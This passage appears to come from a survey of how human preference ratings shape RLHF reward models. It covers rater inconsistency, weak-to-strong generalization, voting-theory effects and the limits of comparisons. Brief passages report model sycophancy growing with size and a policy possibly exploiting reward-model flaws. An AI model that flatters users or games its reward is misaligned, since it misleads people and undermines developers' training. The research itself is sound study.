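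Some raters seem to score inconsistently because they have no opinion. One PRISM annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent scores for identical exchanges and attributed 25 to the lack of an opinion and another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. For example, an annotator gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

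In PluriHarms, scores for prompts with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. These figures come from only seven pairs of prompts, three of them equivalent, which 100 annotators scored.

Inconsistent annotators were more permissive, which is evidence that ratings lean in one direction. Those with above-median inconsistency scored prompts as 13 points less harmful on average than the others. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The annotators' backgrounds, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the difference in consistency, so developers could not easily use them to screen out inconsistent annotators beforehand.

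Part of the correlation between consistency and higher scores may come from the scale. An annotator who gives every dangerous prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and has the highest possible average. Someone who uses the whole scale has more room to be inconsistent and will have a lower average. The correlation therefore does not show which group judged harm more accurately, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting the inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. They also measured scores, and many people who cannot use a scale consistently can still say which of two answers is better.

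Working conditions could produce a lean as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress may change which answers raters reward. Suppose rested raters choose the better answer 60% of the time and strained raters 35%. If strained raters supply 40% of the ratings, the pooled preference is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 50%

and disappears entirely. With any larger share, the worse answer wins. This can happen even if every rater judges independently, as long as enough of them are under similar strain.

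Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis and have not run the experiment. Most public evidence of strain among annotation workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where people read disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the effects might persist when these workers move to preference ratings. Developers could check by comparing ratings from the same people at different times, but public datasets rarely record workloads or breaks.

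### Looking past a supervisor's mistakes

A model trained on flawed labels doesn't necessarily copy every flaw. A language model already has many abilities from its original training text, and the labels may only teach it which ones to use. Similarly, a student given an answer key with occasional errors might work out the rule the key was meant to follow.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with small models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

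PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the large model trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time, a student that is right 75% of the time has recovered half the gap, which is a PGR of 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

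The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | up from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
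| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps in size | clear improvement, especially for large students |
| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT answers | about 10%, almost never above 20% | up by 10–20 percentage points |

Burns and colleagues improved results on the language tasks by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. For chess, they used a chain of models, each labelling examples for a slightly larger one. The chain helped little on the language tasks and not at all on preference prediction. Preference prediction improved when they first trained the student to continue the text of the conversations, without telling it which answers people had preferred.

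The students did better than their supervisors partly because they did not copy all of their supervisors' errors. With unlimited examples, a student trained only to match its supervisor should reproduce those errors, and its PGR should fall to zero. In practice, the examples were limited, and larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did. This may be because a small model's mistakes are irregular and hard to learn, while the large model has already learned the correct rule.

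On preference prediction, students did start to learn their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about five percentage points, but finding that peak requires correct labels. More labels from a flawed supervisor can therefore make a student worse, even though the first few thousand helped.

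Another experiment suggests that a student may represent the correct answer internally while copying the supervisor's answer in its output. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to the large models' internal activity, and it was right 72% of the time. After they trained the models on the flawed labels, the same kind of classifier was right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for models trained fully on correct labels. A developer with some trustworthy labels might use them to recover judgements that the flawed labels had not erased.

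In these experiments, Burns and colleagues tested classifiers and reward models but did not train a policy, which might have exploited the reward models' remaining flaws. The correct labels in the preference task were also human ratings, so even a PGR of 100% would only have recovered people's own preferences, including any shared preference for flattery or confident prose.

### When the preferences change

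A reward model used in RLHF soon has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether student models that outperform their supervisor models on familiar data also do so on unfamiliar data. They used three datasets of helpfulness preferences and three of harmlessness preferences, which differed in their prompts, answer style and method of collecting ratings. They trained on one dataset and tested on the others of the same kind. The supervisors had between one and two billion parameters, and the students had eight billion.

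The gains did not reliably transfer to other datasets. One student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on new examples from that dataset, but by only 0.52 points on another dataset, RAIL. Le and colleagues also tried the confidence term that Burns and colleagues had used. A student trained with it on PKU-SafeRLHF had a PGR of more than 1,500% on that dataset, but did slightly worse than its supervisor on the Anthropic data.

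Such a PGR is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. If a supervisor scores 80.0%, the large model trained on correct labels 80.1% and the student 81.5%, the student gains only 1.5 points but has a PGR of 1,500%. The measure is informative only when the large model clearly outperforms the supervisor. Le and colleagues also report the student's lead over its supervisor in percentage points, which does not have this problem.

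SEAM, a method in which the strong model writes reasons and the weak one then chooses the label, had the opposite problem. In one test it beat the supervisor by 9.95 and 6.25 points on two unfamiliar datasets but fell 15.67 points behind on the training dataset. Le and colleagues propose another method, which penalises the student when its internal representations drift far from those it had before training. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained this way scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on unfamiliar data.

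Some of these failures may have occurred because the people who rated helpfulness for one dataset wanted something different from the people who rated it for another, not because students copied a supervisor's mistakes. A student that learned the first group's preferences perfectly could still do badly on the second dataset. The results do show that beating a supervisor on familiar examples is weak evidence that a reward model has learned a general idea of quality.

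### A small model in place of a person

Burns and colleagues say their results may be too optimistic about human supervision, partly because human errors may be much easier for a model to copy than a small model's errors. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a future model may be very good at predicting what a person would say, mistakes included. The student models in their experiments had no earlier training that prepared them to predict a small model's mistakes.

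Flattery is a likely example. People's writing contains many examples of someone pleasing a listener, so a model can easily learn what a user wants to hear. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that Perez and colleagues observed that sycophancy tends to increase with model size, whereas in the language tasks larger students copied fewer errors. The two findings come from different kinds of test, but both would be expected if human biases are easier for large models to learn than a small model's errors.

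The student models' training text also probably included people discussing many of the tasks, so a supervisor's labels may have done little more than elicit answers that people had already given. Knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to elicit.

As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used labels from AlexNet, an early image classifier, to train a stronger model that had learned from pictures without labels. The stronger model still became considerably more accurate than AlexNet. This makes it less likely that the effect depends entirely on having seen the answers before, although classifying pictures is easy for people.

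In other respects, a small model is a weaker supervisor than a human rater. A person can take longer over a difficult pair, run the code, look up a claim or ask a colleague, while the small models labelled every example in a single attempt. People can also learn that flattery sways them and change the instructions they give to raters.

Burns and colleagues suggest checking the comparison with people, for example by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise a strong model. In a similar test with adults, researchers would train a model on non-specialists' ratings of answers to technical questions, then ask specialists to judge the result. Unlike the tests with small models, this one would include the mistakes that people share.

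## Does pooling many raters favour the median rater's choice?

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. One reader wants two lines and another wants a full page, but a single reward model has to rank both answers. One summary of the result is that training converges on the preferences of the median rater, the person in the middle when we line the raters up by taste. If that is right, the model stops improving for everyone far from the middle, however many ratings the developer collects.

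### Five raters and five lengths

Suppose five raters want answers of 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 words, and each prefers whichever of two answers is closer to the length they want. The developer has one answer of each length and shows every pair to all five raters. Each cell in the table gives the number of raters who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

| Answer | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | Total |
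|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 100 words | 4 | – | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 200 words | 3 | 3 | – | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 500 words | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 4 | 10 |
| 1,000 words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 4 |

The 200-word answer wins all four of its majority votes. The rater who wants 200 words and the two who want more prefer it to a shorter answer, while that same rater and the two who want fewer prefer it to a longer one. This is an instance of the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black derived in 1948. The theorem holds when the options lie along a line, each voter has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it, and the group decides between pairs of options by majority vote. An odd number of voters ensures that there is a single median voter.

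The winning answer depends only on the order of the raters' preferred lengths. If the fifth rater wanted 10,000 words instead of 1,000, the 200-word answer would still win, although the average preferred length would rise from 370 words to 2,170.

A reward model, however, learns from how many raters took each side as well as from which side won. The totals in the last column are Borda counts, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter prefers it to another option. The 100-word and 200-word answers tie at 13 points. The 100-word answer loses to the 200-word one but makes up the points by beating the 50-word answer 4–1, while the 200-word answer beats the 50-word answer only 3–2.

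The tie depends on which answers the developer chose to compare, even when the raters' preferred lengths stay the same. Without the 50-word answer, the 200-word answer wins by 10 points to 9. Adding a 40-word answer to the original five makes the 100-word answer win by 17 points to 16.

### What a reward model adds up

A standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count when raters with different preferences supply the ratings, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved. Their theorem assumes unlimited ratings, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. The reason lies in the Bradley–Terry loss, which is lowest when the following holds for every answer a:

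average over b of the observed share who prefer a to b = average over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The left side is the answer's average win rate, which is its Borda count divided by the number of comparisons. The right side rises with the score r(a), so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) derive the same equation in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, with an extra term for the penalty that developers often place on large scores. This term does not change how the answers rank.

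In the length example, a fitted reward model scores the 100-word and 200-word answers equally, about 0.53 above the 50-word and 500-word ones. If the starting model produces all five lengths equally often and the KL penalty coefficient is 0.1, the best policy produces 100-word and 200-word answers about half the time each. The policy hardly ever produces the 50-word answer, but if that answer is left out of the comparisons, the 200-word answer scores 0.22 above the 100-word one and the best policy produces it about nine times as often.

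The extra 40-word answer is nearly a copy of the 50-word one. Near-copies are common in real data because language models often write several similar answers to a prompt. Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-copies can change the scores from standard RLHF, and propose giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. They tested the standard and weighted methods on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the annotators. Adding near-copies changed the standard reward model's scores significantly more than the weighted model's.

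Borda counts also give raters a reason to lie. The rater who wants 500 words prefers the 200-word answer to the 100-word one. By falsely ranking 50 words above 100, this rater can take a point from the 100-word answer and break the 13–13 tie in favour of 200 words. Nobody gains by lying this way in majority votes between options along a line. A lone annotator seldom knows enough about the other ratings to exploit a Borda count, but an organised group might.

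### A majority that hardly cares

Neither rule directly accounts for how much each rater cares. Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer a plain answer to an expert one, while the other 40% find the plain answer useless.

| | Plain answer | Expert answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Value to 40% of raters | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average value | 0.60 | 0.94 |

If every rater picks the answer they value more, the plain answer wins 60% of comparisons and scores 0.41 higher. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1 and a starting model that produces both equally often, the best policy gives the plain answer 58 times as often as the expert one. Collecting more ratings would only make the 60% estimate more precise, so the average value would stay close to 0.60 even though 0.94 was available.

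Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Their ratings train the chatbot to mention the grants less. Most users gain a little, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

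A developer can't solve this by analysing the same ratings differently. Suppose instead that the 60% value the plain answer at 1.0 and the expert one at 0, while the 40% value them at 0.9 and 1.0. The plain answer now averages 0.96 and the expert one 0.40, so the plain answer is the right choice, but the ratings are still 60 to 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only which answer each rater preferred can always rank answers by average benefit.

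They also identify a condition under which the standard method does get the order right. The differences between individual raters' opinions of an answer and the average opinion of it must be independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, for example the same bell curve. The plain and expert answers break this condition because raters nearly agree about the expert answer, which they value at 0.9 or 1.0, but disagree widely about the plain one.

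A reward model can fail to rank the best answer first even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose that an answer's benefit to a rater falls by the same amount for each word it is above or below the rater's desired length. The 200-word answer then has the highest average benefit, and whenever two lengths differ in average benefit, the majority votes for the better one. But when the 40-word answer is included, the reward model ranks the 100-word answer first.

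Inconsistent raters make the problem less severe, because people choose more erratically when they care less. Suppose a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of cases, and the Bradley–Terry formula describes smaller differences. The 60% who slightly prefer the plain answer now choose it only 61% of the time, while the other 40% almost always choose the expert one. The plain answer's share falls to

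0.6 × 0.61 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 37%

and the reward model correctly prefers the expert answer. The plain answer wins again only if the raters who mildly prefer it are consistent enough to choose it more than five times out of six.

Even when raters are inconsistent, though, no method can always recover the average of their scores, according to another theorem by Procaccia and colleagues. This holds even with two raters, two answers and unlimited ratings, and the error can be arbitrarily large. For example, a rater whose scores for two answers differ by 10 picks the favourite 99.995% of the time. If the difference were 20, the rater would pick it more than 99.9999% of the time. The average difference across the two raters would rise by 5, but the ratings would barely change, and a tiny shift in the other rater's preferences would hide that change completely.

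### How much benefit can pooling lose?

The possible loss is limited if everyone values every answer between 0 and 1. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out the limit for several training methods. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of the policy it produces, in the worst case over all possible user groups. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. In the example with perfectly consistent raters, choosing the plain answer gives a ratio of 0.94/0.60, or 1.57.

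Gölz and colleagues assume that each user has their own values u and chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

This β measures how reliably a user picks the answer they value more, and is unrelated to the KL penalty. If a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99% of cases, β is log 99, or about 4.6.

If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

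(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

Suppose β = 4.6 and 4.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 95.5% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.02. The first group almost always chooses the special answer, while the second chooses almost at random with a slight lean against it, so the special answer wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly. The ratings therefore give no sign that the special answer is better, even though its average value is more than twice that of the others (0.045 against 0.019).

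Nash learning from human feedback, a method that Munos and colleagues introduced, achieves this best possible guarantee. It replaces the single score per answer with a game between two copies of the policy. Each copy chooses how often to produce each answer, and gains when raters prefer its answer to the other's. The method trains the policy toward an equilibrium, a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. In the length example, with no limit on drift from the starting model, the equilibrium is to produce the 200-word answer every time. Adding or removing short answers doesn't change this, since none of them beats the 200-word answer.

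| How often a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | β | Distortion of Nash learning | Most that RLHF's distortion can be with no limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 12.0 |

A distortion of 2.34 means that users get at least 43% of the best achievable average benefit. The guarantee weakens as users become more reliable, because reliable choices reveal less about how much people care. Nash learning would also pick the plain answer if raters were perfectly consistent.

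The last column gives an upper limit on RLHF's worst-case distortion, and the true value may be lower. Gölz and colleagues show that it is at least about β for large β, roughly twice the figure for Nash learning. In their analysis, direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF.

RLHF can do far worse when the policy has to stay close to the starting model. Consider three answers, again with β = 4.6.

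| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 96% of users | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Value to 4% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Win rate against C | 4.6% | 4.9% | – |

Suppose 70% of users prefer A to B in direct comparisons, but the dataset contains 200 comparisons of each with C for every comparison between A and B. The reward model then scores B slightly above A, because B does slightly better against C. This would be harmless if the policy could produce C, which everyone rates far above both. But if the starting model almost never produces C, the limit on how far the policy can drift from that model prevents it from learning to produce C. The policy instead moves towards B, which is worth about a fifth as much as A.

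In constructions like this one, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β. If the developer chooses the two answers in a pair together instead of independently, the distortion has no upper limit. The table's guarantee for Nash learning holds in both cases.

The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and those that the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match, so a developer who collects ratings on the current policy's own answers may avoid the exponential result. All of these figures also describe a worst-case population, so they don't measure how much benefit any deployed model loses.

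### What reward models do when annotators split

Real annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

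Annotators with the same tastes can still split often if they make mistakes. If each of four annotators independently picked the better answer 85% of the time, they would split on 48% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore labelled the causes of disagreement by hand in 50 diverging pairs from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
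|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreements between annotators came from matters on which people can reasonably differ. Errors contributed to up to a quarter of the disagreements, and in those cases an annotator who noticed the error was better informed than one who missed it.

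A reward model that had learned where people disagree would give closer scores to the two answers in a divisive pair. Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring how well a small score gap identifies pairs with strongly split preferences. Given one divisive pair and one other pair, random guessing would identify the divisive one 50% of the time. The standard reward models' score gaps did so only 40% to 49% of the time, so they did not help identify disagreement.

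This result is surprising because the Bradley–Terry formula gives two answers equal scores when raters split evenly. It may arise because developers often keep only the majority's choice, so a 3–1 vote is recorded the same way as a unanimous one. But reward models trained on every individual rating did no better. With only a handful of ratings per pair, a reward model has to rely on patterns across many pairs. If most people generally prefer detailed answers, it probably scores the detailed answer much higher even on a prompt where raters are divided.

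Language models acting as judges picked a winner about as often when annotators diverged as when they agreed. On MultiPref, a judge using the instructions from a popular benchmark picked one in 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of pairs on which annotators agreed.

A reward model can instead predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range where people disagree. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained this way identified split pairs 58–65% of the time, and the better design predicted individual choices as accurately as a standard reward model. This is an improvement, but the models are still weak detectors of disagreement.

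Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier used a similar method on a conflict between two sets of instructions. In a dataset from Anthropic, half of the ratings record which answer was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful, but a reward model trained on both halves has no information about which question the rater was answering. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer. The standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of them. Their reward model predicted a range of scores, and when they ranked answers by the bottom of the range, the figure fell to 13%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. When they ranked by the middle of the range instead, the harmful answer came out ahead on 32% of the jailbreaks, so the benefit came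 from marking answers down for disagreement. Neither study went on to train a policy.

### Separate rewards for separate people

A developer who knows which users want which answer doesn't have to choose one for everybody. In the example of the plain and expert answers, giving each group its favourite raises the average value to 1.0. But most of the improvement over the vote's 0.60 would come from giving everyone the expert answer, which is worth 0.94 on average. Personalisation adds much more where tastes conflict strongly, as with the five lengths.

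*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion results to groups. The method trains one policy that takes account of the groups a user belongs to, such as an age band or a level of expertise, and the groups may overlap. As the number of ratings grows, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population, measured against the best single policy for that group. If a group's members share a favourite answer and the policy can reach it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of ratings needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, but halving a group's size roughly doubles the total number of ratings needed.

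The researchers tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. In each run, they recorded the highest distortion among six groups. This averaged 1.08 for their method, 1.28 for Nash learning, and 1.12 for serving the coffees at random with no training. Nash learning raised the average benefit for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the data, which they then set aside, so groups chosen without looking at the data might benefit less. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than training a language model.

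A simulation in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion but is weak evidence. With 60 simulated raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers, separate reward models predicted 68% of choices correctly, while a pooled model predicted 47%. The pooled model did worse than a coin toss, which suggests that it was a poor baseline.

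In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for learning each user's preferences separately. On this view, pooled ratings fit an average user who may not exist, and people with minority tastes in length, tone and formality are badly served on all three at once. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text generation. These gains are only indirect evidence about how well a reward model can learn one person's ratings.

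Detecting a faint preference takes hundreds of comparisons, and few users will ever rate that many pairs. A personal reward model can therefore learn someone's strong tastes directly but has to infer the subtle ones from similar users. Gârbacea expects methods that learn from a few examples to reduce the need for data. Computing looks like less of an obstacle than data, since a developer can store each user's preferences as a small add-on to a shared model, and one existing system serves thousands of these add-ons from a single graphics processor.

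Personalisation also carries risks when it works well. A model that has learned what a user likes can use that to persuade them, and may keep confirming what they already believe. It must store intimate information, and can infer political views or health conditions from apparently harmless preferences. Regulators would find it harder to audit a system that behaves differently for each user. Gârbacea replies that pooled models also impose norms on their users, and proposes letting style, tone and level of detail vary, but not factual accuracy or safety.

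Factual accuracy needs such a limit because a model trained on one person's ratings learns that person's mistakes. In the earlier example, where 20 of 100 raters noticed a factual error and the other 80 judged by style, personal reward models would favour the correct answer for the 20 and the wrong one for most of the rest. Personalisation removes the compromise between raters, but each model is still limited by learning from one user's choices, and some of those limits would remain even if the user never made a mistake.

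### How exact is the claim about the median rater?

For answers that differ only in length, Nash learning with no limit on drift converges on the median rater's choice, as long as raters reliably pick the answer closer to the length they want. RLHF does so only if the set of compared answers happens to favour that choice. If raters are less reliable, the strength of their feelings also matters. Suppose a rater's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from the length they want, and raters choose so erratically that win rates roughly follow average benefit. The 500-word answer then comes first, because the rater who wants 1,000 words strongly dislikes short answers. The same five preferred lengths can therefore lead to an answer of 100, 200 or 500 words.

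Most answers differ in more ways than length, and a rater in the middle on length may be at the extreme on tone, so there may be no median rater. Suppose three raters rank a brief, a friendly and a formal answer from best to worst. The first ranks them brief, friendly, formal; the second friendly, formal, brief; and the third formal, brief, friendly. Brief then beats friendly, friendly beats formal, and formal beats brief, each by two votes to one. The Borda count is a three-way tie, and a model trained with Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time. When taste has many dimensions, such cycles usually occur, leaving no answer that beats every other by majority vote.

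Pooling can also produce a reward model that judges much better than the median rater, because raters' mistakes tend to cancel if they are independent. When raters disagree because some know more, the result depends on how many know more and how the others choose, so a better-informed minority can be outvoted.

Among the answers a policy can produce, RLHF favours the one with the highest average win rate against the other answers in the data. That answer may be close to the median rater's choice when answers vary along one dimension and the compared answers are spread evenly around the middle. Favouring it creates a ceiling on average benefit, because more ratings from the same mix of people on the same answers don't change the ranking.

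That ceiling applies to trade-offs between raters. If every rater prefers a new answer to the old one and ranks answers consistently, the new answer beats everything the old one beat, as well as the old one itself, so its Borda count is higher whatever other answers are compared. A model trained on pooled ratings can therefore keep making improvements that all its raters recognise and want, such as fixing an obvious bug, even when it has stopped getting closer to the tastes of raters who were outvoted.

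## Would unlimited error-free comparisons remove the limit?

Even if a single rater compared every pair of answers a model might give and never made a mistake, the rater's choices wouldn't show how much better each preferred answer is. A developer needs to know this whenever a change helps on some questions and hurts on others, because one serious error may matter more than many small improvements in style.

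Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that unlimited, error-free comparisons can still leave a model far below the best it could become. Their proof assumes that the developer can request comparisons of any two answers to any question during training.

### Questions as voters

Zhao and colleagues treat a model as a fixed set of strategies, such as answering directly or checking every step, and a rule that picks one for each question. They assume that the model learned the strategies from its original training text and that RLHF changes only the rule. This simplification draws on evidence that later training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, such as the finding that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well.

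The rule first sorts questions into internal categories, then picks a strategy for each category. Because there are far more questions than categories, the model often has to use one strategy for many different questions. Picking that strategy is like holding an election in which the strategies are the candidates and each question is a ballot that ranks them by the quality of the answers they produce.

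In the paper's example, a model cannot tell three questions apart and must choose one of three strategies for all of them. With the table's settings for the example's two adjustable values, strategy C is worth 0.9 on every question.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on question 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
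| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Borda score | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A strategy earns two Borda points for each first place and one for each second place. C has the highest total value but never ranks first, so A wins.

A reward model leads to the same choice, even though its input includes the question. If the comparisons are perfectly consistent and training penalizes large scores, the model gives the best answer to each question some score s, the middle one 0 and the worst −s. A's scores then add up to s, C's to 0 and B's to −s. Nash learning would also choose A, which beats each of the others on two questions out of three.

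As with the plain and expert answers, analysing the same comparisons differently can't solve the problem. If C were worth 0.1 on each question instead of 0.9, every ranking would stay the same, but A would be the right choice, with a total of 2 against C's 0.3. Because the comparisons are identical in both cases, any method that correctly picks C in the first would also pick it in the second, where it is the wrong choice.

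The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as a rule that favours broadly acceptable compromises, which seems to contradict this example. But the outcome depends on which other strategies are available. If two poor strategies ranked just below C on every question, C would beat A by nine points to eight. RLHF can therefore choose a reliable second-best, but in that case it would choose C even if C were worth only 0.1.

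### How large the loss can be

The paper's main theorem covers any starting model and any training method that uses only comparisons. For some objective, meaning some way of assigning values to answers,

(average value of the best model that training could produce) / (average value of the model it does produce) ≥ c · √m

where m is the number of strategies and c is a fixed positive constant. The theorem requires questions to far outnumber both strategies and categories. The ratio is again a distortion, but here it arises with one perfect rater, whereas Gölz and colleagues studied losses from disagreement between raters.

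A simplified version of the proof uses 100 strategies and a model that can't tell any questions apart. The questions fall evenly into ten groups. Strategy 1 ranks first in the first group, strategy 2 in the second, and so on, with the remaining strategies in a fixed order. Any policy the training method produces from all these rankings must use at least one of the first ten strategies, say strategy 7, no more than 10% of the time.

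Now suppose that strategy 7 is worth almost 1 on the questions in its own group, where everything else is worth almost nothing. On all other questions, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings. Always using strategy 7 gives an average value of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

while the trained policy gets at most

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019

or 5.7 times less. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same construction gives a factor of 51. The training method could not have avoided this, because the rankings would have been identical if strategy 3 had been the valuable one.

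As with pooled ratings, raters' inconsistency can reveal how much they care, but only if the developer knows how consistency relates to value. Suppose raters choose A over B with probability u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)), where u is an answer's value. Answers worth 1 and 0.1 on one question then produce the same 91% preference as answers worth 0.01 and 0.001 on another, so a developer can't tell from the ratings which question matters more. Zhao and colleagues prove that with this kind of noise the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to m.

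### Why comparisons might discourage careful reasoning

Zhao and colleagues use their result to explain why RLHF has worked well for following instructions and for safety but less well for reasoning. Their main example is backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a solution, goes back to an earlier step and tries again. Backtracking sometimes corrects a wrong answer, but when the first attempt was right, it only makes the solution longer. It may therefore be the best strategy overall and still lose most individual comparisons. A polite tone, by contrast, probably improves the answer to almost every question, so comparing answers one question at a time loses little.

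Their first experiment tested whether reasoning models tolerate errors better than ordinary chat models. They disrupted two models working through 25 problems, for example by inserting the word "not" every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy fell from 40% to 28% for an ordinary chat model, but stayed at 56% for a related model trained on examples of reasoning. Inserting "\*MEOW\*", however, reduced the reasoning model's accuracy to 44%.

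Zhao and colleagues also examined how DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, backtracked on ten problems. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro to label each instance, and it classified the vast majority as correcting no real mistake. They conclude that R1 can't detect when it needs to backtrack and has learned to do it often.

In the third experiment, they generated several answers to each of 50 mathematics problems and 50 questions from LiveBench, a general test of language models. Where possible, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro again replaced a human rater and received either detailed instructions or a brief request to pick the better answer.

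| Backtracking answer and instructions | Preferred no backtracking: LiveBench | Preferred no backtracking: mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Longest available, detailed | 52% | 78% |
| Longest available, brief | 70% | 94% |
| Shortest available, detailed | 56% | 72% |
| Shortest available, brief | 70% | 78% |

The preference persisted in comparisons between the shortest answers of each kind, so extreme length doesn't fully explain it. But no people took part, and a reader given two correct solutions has good reason to prefer the more direct one. Because both answers in every pair were correct, the experiment also left out the cases where backtracking is most useful.

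Including those cases might not be enough. Suppose a direct strategy solves 60% of problems and a backtracking strategy solves 80%, independently of each other. Raters always prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, but choose the direct answer 75% of the time when both are correct or both are wrong. The backtracking strategy wins

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.56 = 46%

of comparisons, despite being right far more often. A reward model that recognised only the strategy would favour the direct one. A reward model that could also recognise correct answers might learn that correctness matters much more than brevity, and favour backtracking after all.

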